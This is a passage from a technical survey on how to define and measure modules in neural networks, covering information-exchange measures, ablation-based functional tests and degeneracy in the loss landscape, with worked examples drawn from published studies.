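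Janzing and colleagues also propose five postulates for measures of causal strength and show that their own measure satisfies them. One postulate, locality, requires the strength of B→C to depend only on how C responds to its inputs and on how often those inputs occur together, so it should not matter whether A drives B or B drives A. Ay and Polani's flow violates locality when one fixes A, as the chain circuit shows. But Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every good measure must satisfy the postulates, and say that the choice may depend on what the measure is for. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) takes up this point. It recommends pairing a causal measure with a plain causal question that the measure answers, and finds no such question here.

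For modularity, we want to know how much C's behaviour would change if it were cut off from B. The measure works well for this when there is one connection, but the strengths of several connections do not add up to their combined strength. Suppose three neurons copy the same bit and a fourth outputs their majority value. Cutting one of the three connections changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0. Cutting two gives 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. In the XOR circuit, the combined strength is instead less than the sum, as the connections from A and B have a strength of 1 bit each and also 1 bit together. Scoring a partition therefore requires cutting all the connections between two modules at once.

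When several connections are cut, the loose ends can be fed independently, as Janzing and colleagues do, or together. In the earlier example, two neurons in one module always have equal activations and connect to a neuron elsewhere with weights 3 and −3. If their activations are fair bits, shuffling them independently breaks the cancellation half of the time, and the measured exchange is 1 bit. Shuffling them as a pair preserves the cancellation and gives 0. Shuffling a whole module together seems better for measuring modularity, because the cancellation can be seen without looking outside the module. In the XOR circuit, A and B can belong to different modules, in which case the cancellation does matter.

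### Usable information

Another response to the factoring example is to ask what the receiver could have worked out for itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. Mutual information counts an encrypted message as fully informative about its contents, since somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. They instead choose a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, and define

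usable information(B→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|B)

Here H_V(C) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in V that does not see B, and H_V(C|B) is the average surprise of the best one that does. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) fixes the failure of subtraction by using a conditional version, the usable information that one variable gives about another beyond what a third gives. Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, B computes their XOR, and C copies B. The conditional mutual information of B and C given the input is 0. But a predictor that can only turn a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability gets nothing useful from the two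 input bits, whereas with B it predicts C perfectly, so B supplies 1 usable bit beyond the input. This kind of predictor is a sensible choice for V because it can do about as much as the neuron that receives the signal.

However, usable information is calculated from observations, so it can't distinguish communication from the effect of shared inputs. If C computed the XOR without any link to B, the usable information would still be 1 bit. Usable information can differ between the two directions, but the difference depends on which variable is easier to predict from the other, which is not always the direction of cause and effect.

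Applied to the three circuits, with no conditioning except where stated, the measures give these numbers of bits:

| Measure | Shared input | Chain | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mutual information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 formula as printed | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Ay and Polani's flow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same flow, with A fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 formula for each value of A, averaged, with C's frequencies from intervened runs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
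| Janzing and colleagues' strength | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues' usable information | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Continuous activations

Real activations are continuous, which is a problem for all the measures based on counting frequencies. If the inputs a and b in the two-chain network are independent fair bits, then y2 = b + 0.2a is 0, 0.2, 1 or 1.2. The exact value determines a, so the first chain sends the second a full bit. It would still send a full bit if the connection's weight were 0.0001 instead of 0.2, because information measured exactly does not depend on the strength of a connection, provided that it is not zero. The problem is worse with continuous inputs, since two deterministically coupled continuous variables have infinite mutual information, as Janzing and colleagues note.

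The 2022 proposal sorts activations into about ten bins and treats each bin as one value, so the result depends on the bins. If y2's bins are 0.5 wide, then 0 and 0.2 fall into the same bin, as do 1 and 1.2, and the first chain sends 0 bits. If the bins are 0.1 wide, it sends 1 bit.

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, used 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins to measure the information that passes along single connections. More bins gave larger values, but the curve of information against weight kept its shape. This is somewhat reassuring, because if changing the number of bins only multiplied every exchange by the same constant, the constant would cancel when we divide the average exchange by the minimum. But the two-chain example shows that the number of bins can affect exchanges unequally, at least when connections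 are weak, as those between modules should be.

An alternative is to add noise. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) treats a network's output as a bell curve around the computed value, with a width equal to the network's typical error. A difference of 0.2 in y2 then counts for almost a full bit if the noise is much smaller than 0.2 and for almost nothing if it is much larger, so weak influences again count for less, as they should. Unlike bins, this method also gives a reason for the chosen precision, but the typical error is only available for outputs, so one would have to choose a noise level for hidden neurons in some other way.

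Bins have a further problem when B and C are whole modules. Fifty neurons with ten bins each have 10⁵⁰ possible joint states, so nearly every one of the 60,000 MNIST training images would produce its own state. Each module's state would then identify the image, so any two modules of this size would share about log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits, whatever their connections. This makes the measure useless for comparing pairs of modules, even if the training set is the distribution of interest and counting frequencies in it therefore introduces no error.

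Xu and colleagues review ways of estimating mutual information without bins. They find that one method's estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, and that another's errors grow exponentially with the true value. Their alternative, usable information, is easier to estimate. For a simple family of predictors, four times as much data typically halves the bound on the error. If the predictors are linear, with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information amounts to the variance that a linear regression explains. A researcher could also fit such predictors to runs in which they intervene on the network, which would deal with shared inputs too. The same approach would work for modules that are subspaces, such as those in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026).

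### Activations that training never produced

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. In the XOR circuit, C is never 1 in normal runs, and the measured bit comes entirely from pairs of A and B values that never occur in those runs. Training doesn't select for any particular behavior in such a state, so a large network's response there might be an accident.

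Drawing B's values from P(b) partly answers this objection, because every value of B then occurs in training and only its combination with the rest of the network is new. Janzing and colleagues similarly prefer to measure the influence B has when its values occur at their usual frequencies, rather than the largest influence it could have, which would give weight to values that rarely or never occur. Mattsson and colleagues instead set a layer's activations to random noise. They wanted to measure a property of the network that does not change with the data, since a network also has to handle inputs it has not seen. P(b) is the more natural choice for defining modules relative to the training distribution. Comparing the two methods on the same network would show how much the choice matters.

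Some unusual combinations are unavoidable, because if B took only values that fit the input, the input would determine them again and the conditional information would return to 0. Drawing B's values from similar inputs reduces the problem, but B then varies less and appears to send less information.

### Exchange in both directions

A module usually spans several layers. Module B might have neurons in layers 1 and 3 and module C in layers 2 and 4, so that signals go from B to C, back to B, and to C again. The 2022 proposal included ideas for measuring communication in this case but no settled method.

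For recurrent networks, in which activations feed back over time, researchers have often used transfer entropy, the information that B's past gives about C's next state beyond what C's own past gives. Ay and Polani showed that it can miss an exchange completely. If two units copy each other's state at every step, starting from opposite states, both alternate between 0 and 1. Each unit's past already predicts its future, so transfer entropy is 0. Two isolated units that each flip their own state at every step would alternate in exactly the same way. Interventions can distinguish the two cases, giving an information flow of 1 bit per step for the copying units and 0 for the isolated ones.

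Transfer entropy stays low even if the copies are slightly unreliable. By Janzing and colleagues' formulas, an error rate of 1% gives a transfer entropy of about 0.06 bits and a causal strength of about 0.92. Directed information has the same problem because it also conditions on the receiver's past. *Directed Information* (2026) uses it to divide the mutual information between two series exactly into a forward and a backward part. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which is about life and agency, uses interventions to separate outward from inward responses across a boundary.

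Janzing and colleagues proved that, in a feedforward network, the strength of a set of connections is the sum of the strengths of the connections into each receiving neuron. This suggests a practical way to measure the connections between two modules. One can take each neuron in turn, shuffle its inputs from the other module while keeping those from its own, and measure how much the neuron's output changes. Adding up the results gives the total strength of the connections in both directions. Each step needs only one neuron's recorded inputs, so the whole network does not have to be rerun.

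The drawback is that a bit is counted once for each neuron that receives it. If a neuron in B sends a single bit to ten neurons in C that all copy it, the total is 10 bits. If the bit first went to one neuron in C, which passed it on to the other nine, the total would be 1 bit. Two networks with the same behaviour can therefore have very different scores, as with n-cut, though here the wiring inside C does differ.

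### Searching for the best partition

Even a network of 100 neurons has too many possible splits to test them all, and each split requires its own set of intervened runs. The 2022 proposal includes three ways to reduce the work. A random sample of splits is enough to estimate the average. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best splits found so far, can search for the minimum. A measure that takes less computation, possibly even one based on weights, can guide most of that search, with occasional checks against the true exchange. The average is easy to estimate this way, but a search that misses the best split will overestimate the minimum and make the network look less modular than it is.

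The missing weighting for uneven splits is a serious gap. Suppose we divide the information exchanged across a split by the number of pairs of neurons on opposite sides of it. In a network of 100 neurons, a split into 10 and 90 whose parts exchange 0.9 bits then ties with an even split whose parts exchange 2.5 bits, because both come to 0.001 bits per pair. If we use the weighted value to choose the split but report the unweighted exchange, a tiny change in the network can make the result jump from 0.9 to 2.5 bits.

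He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied such jumps in integrated information, a quantity from the science of consciousness. Its calculation also uses a size-weighted score to choose a split, then reports the unweighted loss. The researchers found 849 jumps in a scan of 400 small random networks, and 99% of them changed the value by between 25% and 100%. Near a jump, the number of experiments needed to establish a claim about the value grows with the inverse square of the distance to the jump. Reporting the same weighted value used to choose the split removes the jump in the score. The modules can still change abruptly, but at a tie there is no fact about which of the two splits is better.

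The score also fails when two subnetworks have no connection between them, because they exchange no information and the score divides by zero. Treating the result as infinity, the best possible score, would make all networks with any isolated part tie. Dividing the minimum by the average instead gives 0 for isolated modules and about 1 for a network with no modular structure.

This does not help with neurons that never fire. A single dead neuron, treated as its own module, exchanges nothing with the rest, so any network that contains one would get a perfect score. Weighting by size cannot correct this either, because zero divided by any size is still zero. One would have to remove neurons that exchange nothing before starting, or set a minimum module size. Filan and colleagues had the same problem when small disconnected groups gave some of their networks an n-cut close to zero.

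### Tests on trained networks

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the 2022 measure or its partition procedure to a trained network, although somebody may have tried it informally. In the closest experiment, which is older, Mattsson and colleagues measured what they call effective information, which is the mutual information between one layer and the next when random noise replaces the first layer's activations. Their networks were tiny. One had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons and classified iris flowers. The other had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons and classified the digits 0 to 4 in images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Even so, they used 10 million random samples for each measurement and warned that wider layers might need many more.

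Effective information changed most when the networks were learning fastest, and was generally flat once they had begun to overfit. For a single connection into a neuron with a sigmoid activation, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1, effective information peaked at a weight of about 2.7. With larger weights, the neuron's output is near 0 or 1 most of the time, so less information gets through. This is a direct argument against using the size of weights to measure communication. But the experiment measured exchange between whole layers and did not include a search for modules.

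*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) computes a modularity score from correlations between neurons' responses to interventions. The score measures specialisation rather than the exchange of information between modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) studies networks trained by reinforcement learning. It measures a module's isolation as the share of its connection weight that stays inside the module, and separately compares modules using correlations between activations.

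Researchers can probably run enough interventions to measure how much information the parts of a network exchange, at least when the network is divided into a few large parts. He and colleagues took the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small and, for each of the 16,384 possible subsets, replaced the heads' activations with those from a different prompt. They did this on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which makes over 33 million interventions, and repeated it for five other models of the same design. They were looking for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to a task. But 14 heads can be split into two groups in only 8,191 ways, so a researcher with the same resources could measure the information exchanged between the two groups for every split.

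## Modules as parts that do different jobs

Functional definitions of a module start with the job a part does, such as adding numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. Measuring how much two parts of a network communicate can show that they are separate, but it doesn't show what either part does.

Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to define modules by function, since "this part adds" is a useful description whether the neurons involved form a dense cluster or are scattered across ten layers. In a body, cells with the same job mostly sit together, partly because moving blood and food takes energy. A fully connected layer has no such constraint, so the neurons of an adder could be anywhere in it, and a search for dense clusters might miss them. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, go further and assume that separate wiring is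 useful only to the extent that it supports separate functions.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a network adds numbers and conjugates verbs, each with 95% accuracy. Ablating part B lowers its accuracy at addition to 50% and leaves conjugation at 95%. This could be because addition is more fragile and fails first under any damage. But if ablating part C lowers conjugation to 50% and leaves addition at 95%, that explanation no longer works, because addition has survived damage that impaired conjugation. Together, the two results are a double dissociation, in which ablating one part harms one function and spares another, and ablating a second part does the reverse.

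It matters that each ablation spares the other task. If B and C both contribute to both tasks, but unequally, ablating B might lower addition to 60% and verbs to 85%, and ablating C might do the opposite. The deficits cross over even though neither task has its own part. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Plaut and Shallice, who showed in 1993 that graded damage to a network can produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

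Recording which neurons are active during a task is much easier than ablating them, but activity is weak evidence of function. A neuron that fires only on addition problems may have no effect on the answer, because later neurons don't use its output. Another neuron may be essential for addition even though it fires on every input.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested whether a method from brain imaging, the localizer, finds the units a model needs for a task. A localizer compares activity on two sets of stimuli that differ in one respect. To find units for reasoning about other minds, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then ablated the most responsive 1% of units, setting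 them to zero, in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. This did not do significantly more damage on any benchmark than ablating random units or the least responsive ones. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did significantly more damage than ablating the most responsive. On all three tests of reasoning about other minds, ablating the units picked by the mathematics localizer did more damage than ablating those picked by the localizer for reasoning about other minds.

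The ablations may be part of the problem. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to pick these neurons, and setting them to zero can wreck the whole model by putting it into states it never reaches on its own. Hanna and colleagues prefer to replace an activation with the value it takes on a different input. They also note that ablation shows only that a part is necessary for a task, not that it is sufficient.

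### Important groups and coherent groups

Most functional tests require someone to name the functions first. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tried to avoid this. The researchers clustered the neurons of image classifiers using either the weights or the correlations between their activations. They split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

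The researchers looked for groups of neurons that were important and coherent. A group is important if ablating it lowers accuracy a lot. It is coherent if its neurons seem to work on the same thing. The researchers measured coherence in several ways. One was to ablate the group and take the difference between the accuracy drops for the worst-hit and least-hit classes of image. Another was to construct an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible and record how strongly the group responds.

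To compare a typical group with random ones, they averaged 2x/(x + μ) over all groups, where x is a group's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that the score is about 10% higher. These are the results for clusters that could span the whole network:

| Network and images | Clusters from | Drop in accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
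|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | weights | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MLP, MNIST | activations | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| VGG, small colour photographs | weights | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG, small colour photographs | activations | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |

The averages for importance are mixed, but they hide some unusual clusters. The researchers also ranked each cluster among its random counterparts and combined the ranks into a score, the Fisher statistic, which would be 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups. The score was 1.50 for the weight-based clusters in the VGG network trained on small photographs. A few of these clusters were very important, although the typical one mattered less than a random group.

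A group can be important without having a job of its own, since removing it may harm everything. The difference between classes is the measure closest to a test for dissociation. Every value for it in the table is below 1, which means that ablating a random group usually affected the classes more unevenly. The paper concludes that the groups perform coherent subtasks that are not specific to a class. For instance, a group that detects fur would help to classify both cats and dogs. The evidence for coherence is then mainly the response to a single image. A strong response is unsurprising for the activation-based clusters, because the method grouped neurons that tend to be active together.

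### The same job done twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functions in individual weights. They regard neurons as wires that several computations can share, and weights as where the computing happens. They freeze the weights of a trained network, choose a subtask, and learn, for each weight, the probability of keeping it. Each probability starts at 0.9, and a penalty pushes it down unless the subtask needs the weight. The final mask either keeps a weight unchanged or sets it to zero. The kept weights form a subnetwork for the subtask, and inverting the mask removes exactly those weights.

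Learning a mask might build a new solution instead of finding the one the network uses. Applying the inverted mask checks for this, because removing weights that the network didn't rely on should do little harm.

Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need the same function twice. For the first question, they trained networks either to add or to multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The subnetworks for addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the first and last layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

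For the second question, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could have computed both. The researchers gave a feedforward network one pair of numbers at a time so that it could reuse the same adder. Removing the weights for the first sum lowered accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, but left 94% on the second. Removing the weights for the second sum left 92% on the first and 21% on the second. In an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, the separation was nearly perfect. Removing the weights for the first sum left accuracy at 2% on the first and 100% on the second, while removing those for the second left 99% on the first and 2% on the second.

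The networks had learned addition twice, once in each part. The double dissociation is cleaner than most, yet both parts do the same job. Ablation can therefore show that two parts handle different inputs and outputs without showing whether they compute different things.

Sharing seemed to depend on where the inputs and outputs were rather than on how similar the operations were. In another test, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels the researchers had shuffled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change, and the researchers gave the network a new one each time, but it still reused few of its later weights until it was running out of unused ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because a network has to bring data to the shared part in a consistent format, and ordinary weights transform data whenever they move it. An analyst who finds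 one adder in a network therefore can't assume it is the only one.

The masks also revealed class-specific parts that clustering the neurons had not. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that an image classifier needed only for aeroplanes, it recognised far fewer aeroplanes and mistook them for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Its recognition of other classes suffered little.

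*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) later applied masks to larger image models and to BERT-Small, a small language model. Each task combined two rules, such as "one shape is inside the other" and "the shapes touch". In many models, ablating the subnetwork for one rule left the other largely intact, but most models did not divide the task perfectly.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

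Lange and colleagues asked a more basic question, which is what it means for two neurons to have a similar function. One answer looks upstream, at how the neurons respond to inputs. The other looks downstream, at how they affect the output. The simplest upstream measure is the size of the covariance between two neurons' activations,

S_up(i,j) = | mean of (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) |

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, h̄ᵢ is its average, and the mean runs over all inputs. A downstream measure compares the effects of small changes in the two activations,

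S_down(i,j) = | mean of Σ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ) |

where the sum runs over the outputs yₒ. It is large if the two neurons push the same outputs in the same direction, or consistently in opposite directions. The researchers had one more measure of each kind, and a normalised version of all four, which made eight. For each measure they searched for the clusters with the highest Q, using similarities in place of connection weights.

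Grouping neurons by their upstream inputs can give different modules from grouping them by the downstream outputs they feed. Suppose neurons h1 and h2 both copy input a, while h3 and h4 both copy an independent input b. One output is h1 + h3 and the other is h2 + h4. Grouping by input puts h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, but grouping by output puts h1 with h3 and h2 with h4. Both partitions have a modularity score Q of 0.5, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

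Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to classify MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Measures of the same kind usually gave similar clusters, but upstream clusters had little in common with downstream ones, even though they were always compared within the same layer of the same network. The researchers had expected all eight measures to broadly agree. The difference was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. MNIST may not have a natural modular solution, as the researchers admit, so the difference could be smaller on tasks with clearer parts.

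"Similar function" can refer to at least two properties, and many disputes about whether a part "does" something may arise because people mean different ones. A localizer selects neurons by an upstream property, and ablation tests a downstream one. We would expect the failure that Jamaa and colleagues found if the two properties often belong to different neurons.

A high Q score can also be misleading. Dropout raised Q more than any other kind of regularisation, especially for the upstream measures, because it made neurons within a cluster behave almost identically. Lange and colleagues say this redundancy has little to do with what people normally mean by a module. They suggest it may also explain why dropout makes a network's weights more clusterable.

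### Double dissociations in language models

These studies from 2020 to 2022 used networks that were small even then, and researchers have since looked for specialised parts in language models. Hanna and colleagues studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of objects. For each task they found a circuit, which is a small set of connections between components that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when all other signals are replaced with signals from a different input.

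If form had a system of its own, the circuits for form should overlap heavily with one another, but they overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for use. The median overlap, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number in at least one of the two circuits, was 0.15 between two circuits for form and 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for use. The two measures of similarity disagree here as well, because when the researchers ran one task through another task's circuit, both kinds of circuit did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

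The strongest evidence for specialisation so far comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and scored each neuron by

(activation on the original input − activation on an altered input) × effect of the activation on the answer

The altered input differs just enough to change the right answer, as when 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and also affects the answer, so the method combines the upstream and downstream properties. This may be why it succeeded where localizers had failed, although the two studies also considered different sets of neurons.

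Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from altered inputs, and measured the damage to every other task:

| Neurons from | Fall in accuracy on tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

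The averages were 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them, and the pattern held in all six models. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. This is a fairly clean double dissociation between whole domains, except that social reasoning mostly survives in both cases. Some of the damage within domains probably reflects tasks that are nearly the same, such as several variants of agreement between words.

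The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same layers, which may explain the weaker result of Hanna and colleagues. In their circuits, each layer's block of neurons is a single component, so two tasks that used different neurons in the same block would appear to share that component.

Functions within language separate less cleanly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted damage can isolate circuits for different language functions, such as grammatical fluency. But the patterns of impairment, which the paper models on the language disorders that follow brain injury, are highly entangled.

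### Specialised parts that are not separate

A network can have specialisation without separation, or separation without specialisation. In the factoring example, part B finds the prime factors of 8,051 and part C adds them. Suppose the network answers three kinds of question. "What are the factors of 8,051?" needs only B, "What is 83 + 97?" needs only C, and "What is the sum of the factors of 8,051?" needs both. Ablating B stops the network answering the first kind but leaves the second unaffected, and ablating C does the reverse, which is a perfect double dissociation. Yet if nine questions in ten are of the third kind, C nearly always gets its numbers from B. If all 231 products of two two-digit primes are equally likely, B has to send C log₂ 231 ≈ 7.9 bits each time.

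The specialised systems in the models that Han and colleagues studied may also exchange information. Their example is the end of a detective novel, where predicting the next word can require a model to deduce who is guilty, understand the motives and work out the path of a bullet, all while parsing the sentences. They expect the systems to interact, and propose tracing how information passes between them as future work. Their result for language does not rule out such exchange, because the tasks picked out neurons that settle details such as "is" or "are", and a model can probably lose those and still understand a question about physics. Lange and colleagues point out that distinct functions often must share information, since knowing what an object is helps one to locate it.

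Parts can be separate without being specialised. If we delete the connection from h1 to y2 in the two-chain network, n-cut is 0 and no bits pass between the chains, but both chains do the same thing, which is to copy their input. The twin adders that Csordás and colleagues found are a similar case that arose in training.

Grouping neurons by function can produce parts with no internal communication. Lange and colleagues clustered the neurons of a feedforward network one layer at a time. Neurons in the same layer of such a network aren't connected to one another, so none of the clusters is a module under the first-pass definition.

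A defender of the functional view can reply that an analyst needs separation to study a part alone and specialisation to then sum it up in a few words. In the factoring network, the labels "factors" and "adds" are correct, and they are enough to follow the combined questions because B passes on only two numbers. If B and C exchanged intermediate results at every step, the ablations could give the same double dissociation on the simple questions, but nobody could explain the combined answers by studying C alone. The identical chains are easy to study separately, and an analyst who recognises that they do the same job needs to analyse only one of them.

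In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) look for distinct groups of neurons that are both densely connected and perform subtasks. They report that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and specialised. The amount of information each group exchanges with the rest of the network still has to be measured separately.

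## Modules as parts whose parameters can vary independently

A network's parameters can usually change in many ways without altering what the network does. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use this freedom to define modules in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count two parts as separate if a harmless change to one part's parameters never affects which changes to the other part are harmless. They also argue that training should tend to produce networks made of such parts.

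### Free directions

A free direction is a way of changing a network's parameters that leaves its behaviour on the data unchanged. Examples include rescaling h1 in the two-chain network and making any change to the outgoing weights of a neuron that never fires. Free directions also arise when one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others in its layer. Lowering a next-layer neuron's weight on the first neuron and raising its weights on the other two by the same amount leaves its input unchanged, so each neuron in the next layer adds one free direction.

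Bushnaq and colleagues measure changes in behaviour with what they call the behavioural loss,

L(θ) = mean of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

where θ* stands for the trained parameters, θ for the changed ones, and f(x) for the network's output on input x. The mean runs over the training inputs. The ordinary training loss would not work here, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same loss.

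### Two free directions, one degree of freedom

Counting free directions can be misleading. Suppose a network has three parameters and its behavioural loss is w₁². As long as w₁ stays at 0, we can set w₂ and w₃ to anything, so the settings with zero loss form a plane. The network has two free directions and two degrees of freedom.

Now suppose there are two parameters, both 0, and the loss is w₁²w₂². A network has this loss if it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the square of the input averages 1. Changing either weight alone doesn't change the loss, because the other is still 0, so there are again two free directions. But once w₁ is set to 1, the loss is w₂², and w₂ is no longer free. The settings with zero loss form a cross, which is one-dimensional, so there is only one degree of freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues say that free directions interact if moving along one affects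 whether the others stay free.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, provides a way to count degrees of freedom in both cases. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is less than ε. As ε approaches 0, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. Formally,

λ = lim ε · d log V(ε) / dε

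When the loss is w₁², it is below ε if w₁ lies between −√ε and √ε. If w₂ and w₃ each range over a fixed interval, the volume of the region where the loss is below ε is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Each parameter that the data constrain in this way adds ½ to λ, so the effective parameter count is 2λ. Here that count is 1, and w₂ and w₃ are the two degrees of freedom.

For w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, the volume is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The logarithm grows too slowly to change the exponent, so the effective parameter count is again 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. The curvature of the loss would give the wrong count at the point where both weights are 0, because it is zero there in every direction, which would suggest that there are no effective parameters.

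Trained networks always contain some noise, and a small difference in behaviour may not matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stop at a small positive ε, the loss cutoff, instead of taking the limit. The effective parameter count then depends on the cutoff. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.01w², the count is about ½ when ε is far above 0.0001, where the first term dominates, and about 1 when ε is far below 0.0001, where the second term dominates. The researchers describe the choice of cutoff as an open problem. One suggestion is to use the typical difference between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points.

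### Isolated modules and linked modules

The argument starts with two modules, M₁ and M₂, which have separate inputs and outputs. Every parameter is inside M₁, inside M₂, or on a link between them. If all the parameters on the links are 0, nothing in M₁ can affect M₂. Free directions in one module then cannot interact with those in the other, so the modules' degrees of freedom add up.

In the two-chain network without its cross connection, each chain's weights can vary independently of the other chain's. Let p and q be the weights along the first chain, from a to h1 and from h1 to y1, and let r and s be the corresponding weights along the second. For positive inputs and weights, the outputs are y1 = pqa and y2 = rsb. All four weights start at 1, and behaviour stays the same as long as pq = 1 and rs = 1. Four parameters with two conditions leave two degrees of freedom, one in each chain.

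If we restore the cross connection of 0.2, the second output becomes y2 = rsb + 0.2pa. Doubling p and halving q still leaves y1 unchanged, but it now changes y2. The activation of h1 is what Bushnaq and colleagues call a mediating activation, because it belongs to M₁ and affects M₂. To find the free directions in M₁ that cannot interact with those in M₂, they define a constrained loss, which also penalises changes to the mediating activations v₁ to v_m:

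L₁,constrained = L₁ + Σ mean of (vᵢ* − vᵢ)²

Here L₁ is the part of the behavioural loss that involves only M₁'s parameters, vᵢ* is the original value of a mediating activation, and vᵢ is its value after the change. The mean is again over the training inputs. Moving M₁'s parameters along a direction that is free under this loss does not change anything M₂ receives. With the links held fixed, the effective parameter count of the whole network is then the count for M₁ under the constrained loss plus the count for M₂ under its own loss.

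In the two-chain network, the constrained loss for the first chain requires both pq = 1 and p = 1, which makes two effective parameters. The second chain has one. The total is three, compared with two when there was no cross connection, so the link has removed one degree of freedom. (Influence here only runs from M₁ to M₂. If it ran both ways, M₂ would need a constrained loss as well.)

### Weak links and strong links

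The constrained loss gives every link equal importance, however weak. To correct this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each penalty by the square of the link's weight, w. If a change in M₁ shifts a mediating activation by about 1, the output of M₂ shifts by about w, and the loss rises by about w². When w is around √ε or less, this rise is within the cutoff, so the link counts as absent.

For a weight between √ε and 1, the link removes only a fraction of the degrees of freedom that it would remove at a weight of 1. Their formula for this fraction can be written as

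fraction = log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε)

The cross connection of 0.2 removes log 20 / log 100 = 65% of a degree of freedom when the cutoff ε is 0.0001 (so √ε is 0.01), and none when the cutoff is 0.04.

This fraction measures how much a link reduces the volume of parameter settings with low loss. The effective parameter count, strictly defined, depends on how fast that volume shrinks as the cutoff ε falls, so a link of fixed weight would reduce the count by its full share once ε was low enough for the link to matter. The fraction is more useful for comparing links because it is graded, and the argument about training also depends on volume.

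If the links are independent, their fractions add up, which means adding the logarithms of their strengths. The best partition of a network is then the one that "minimises the sum of logs of cutoff-normalised interaction strengths between modules". In symbols, the quantity to minimise is

Σ log(wᵢ/√ε)

where the sum runs over the mediating activations with wᵢ above √ε. With a cutoff of 0.0001, two links of weight 0.1 count as much as one link of weight 1, because log₁₀(0.1/0.01) is 1 and log₁₀(1/0.01) is 2.

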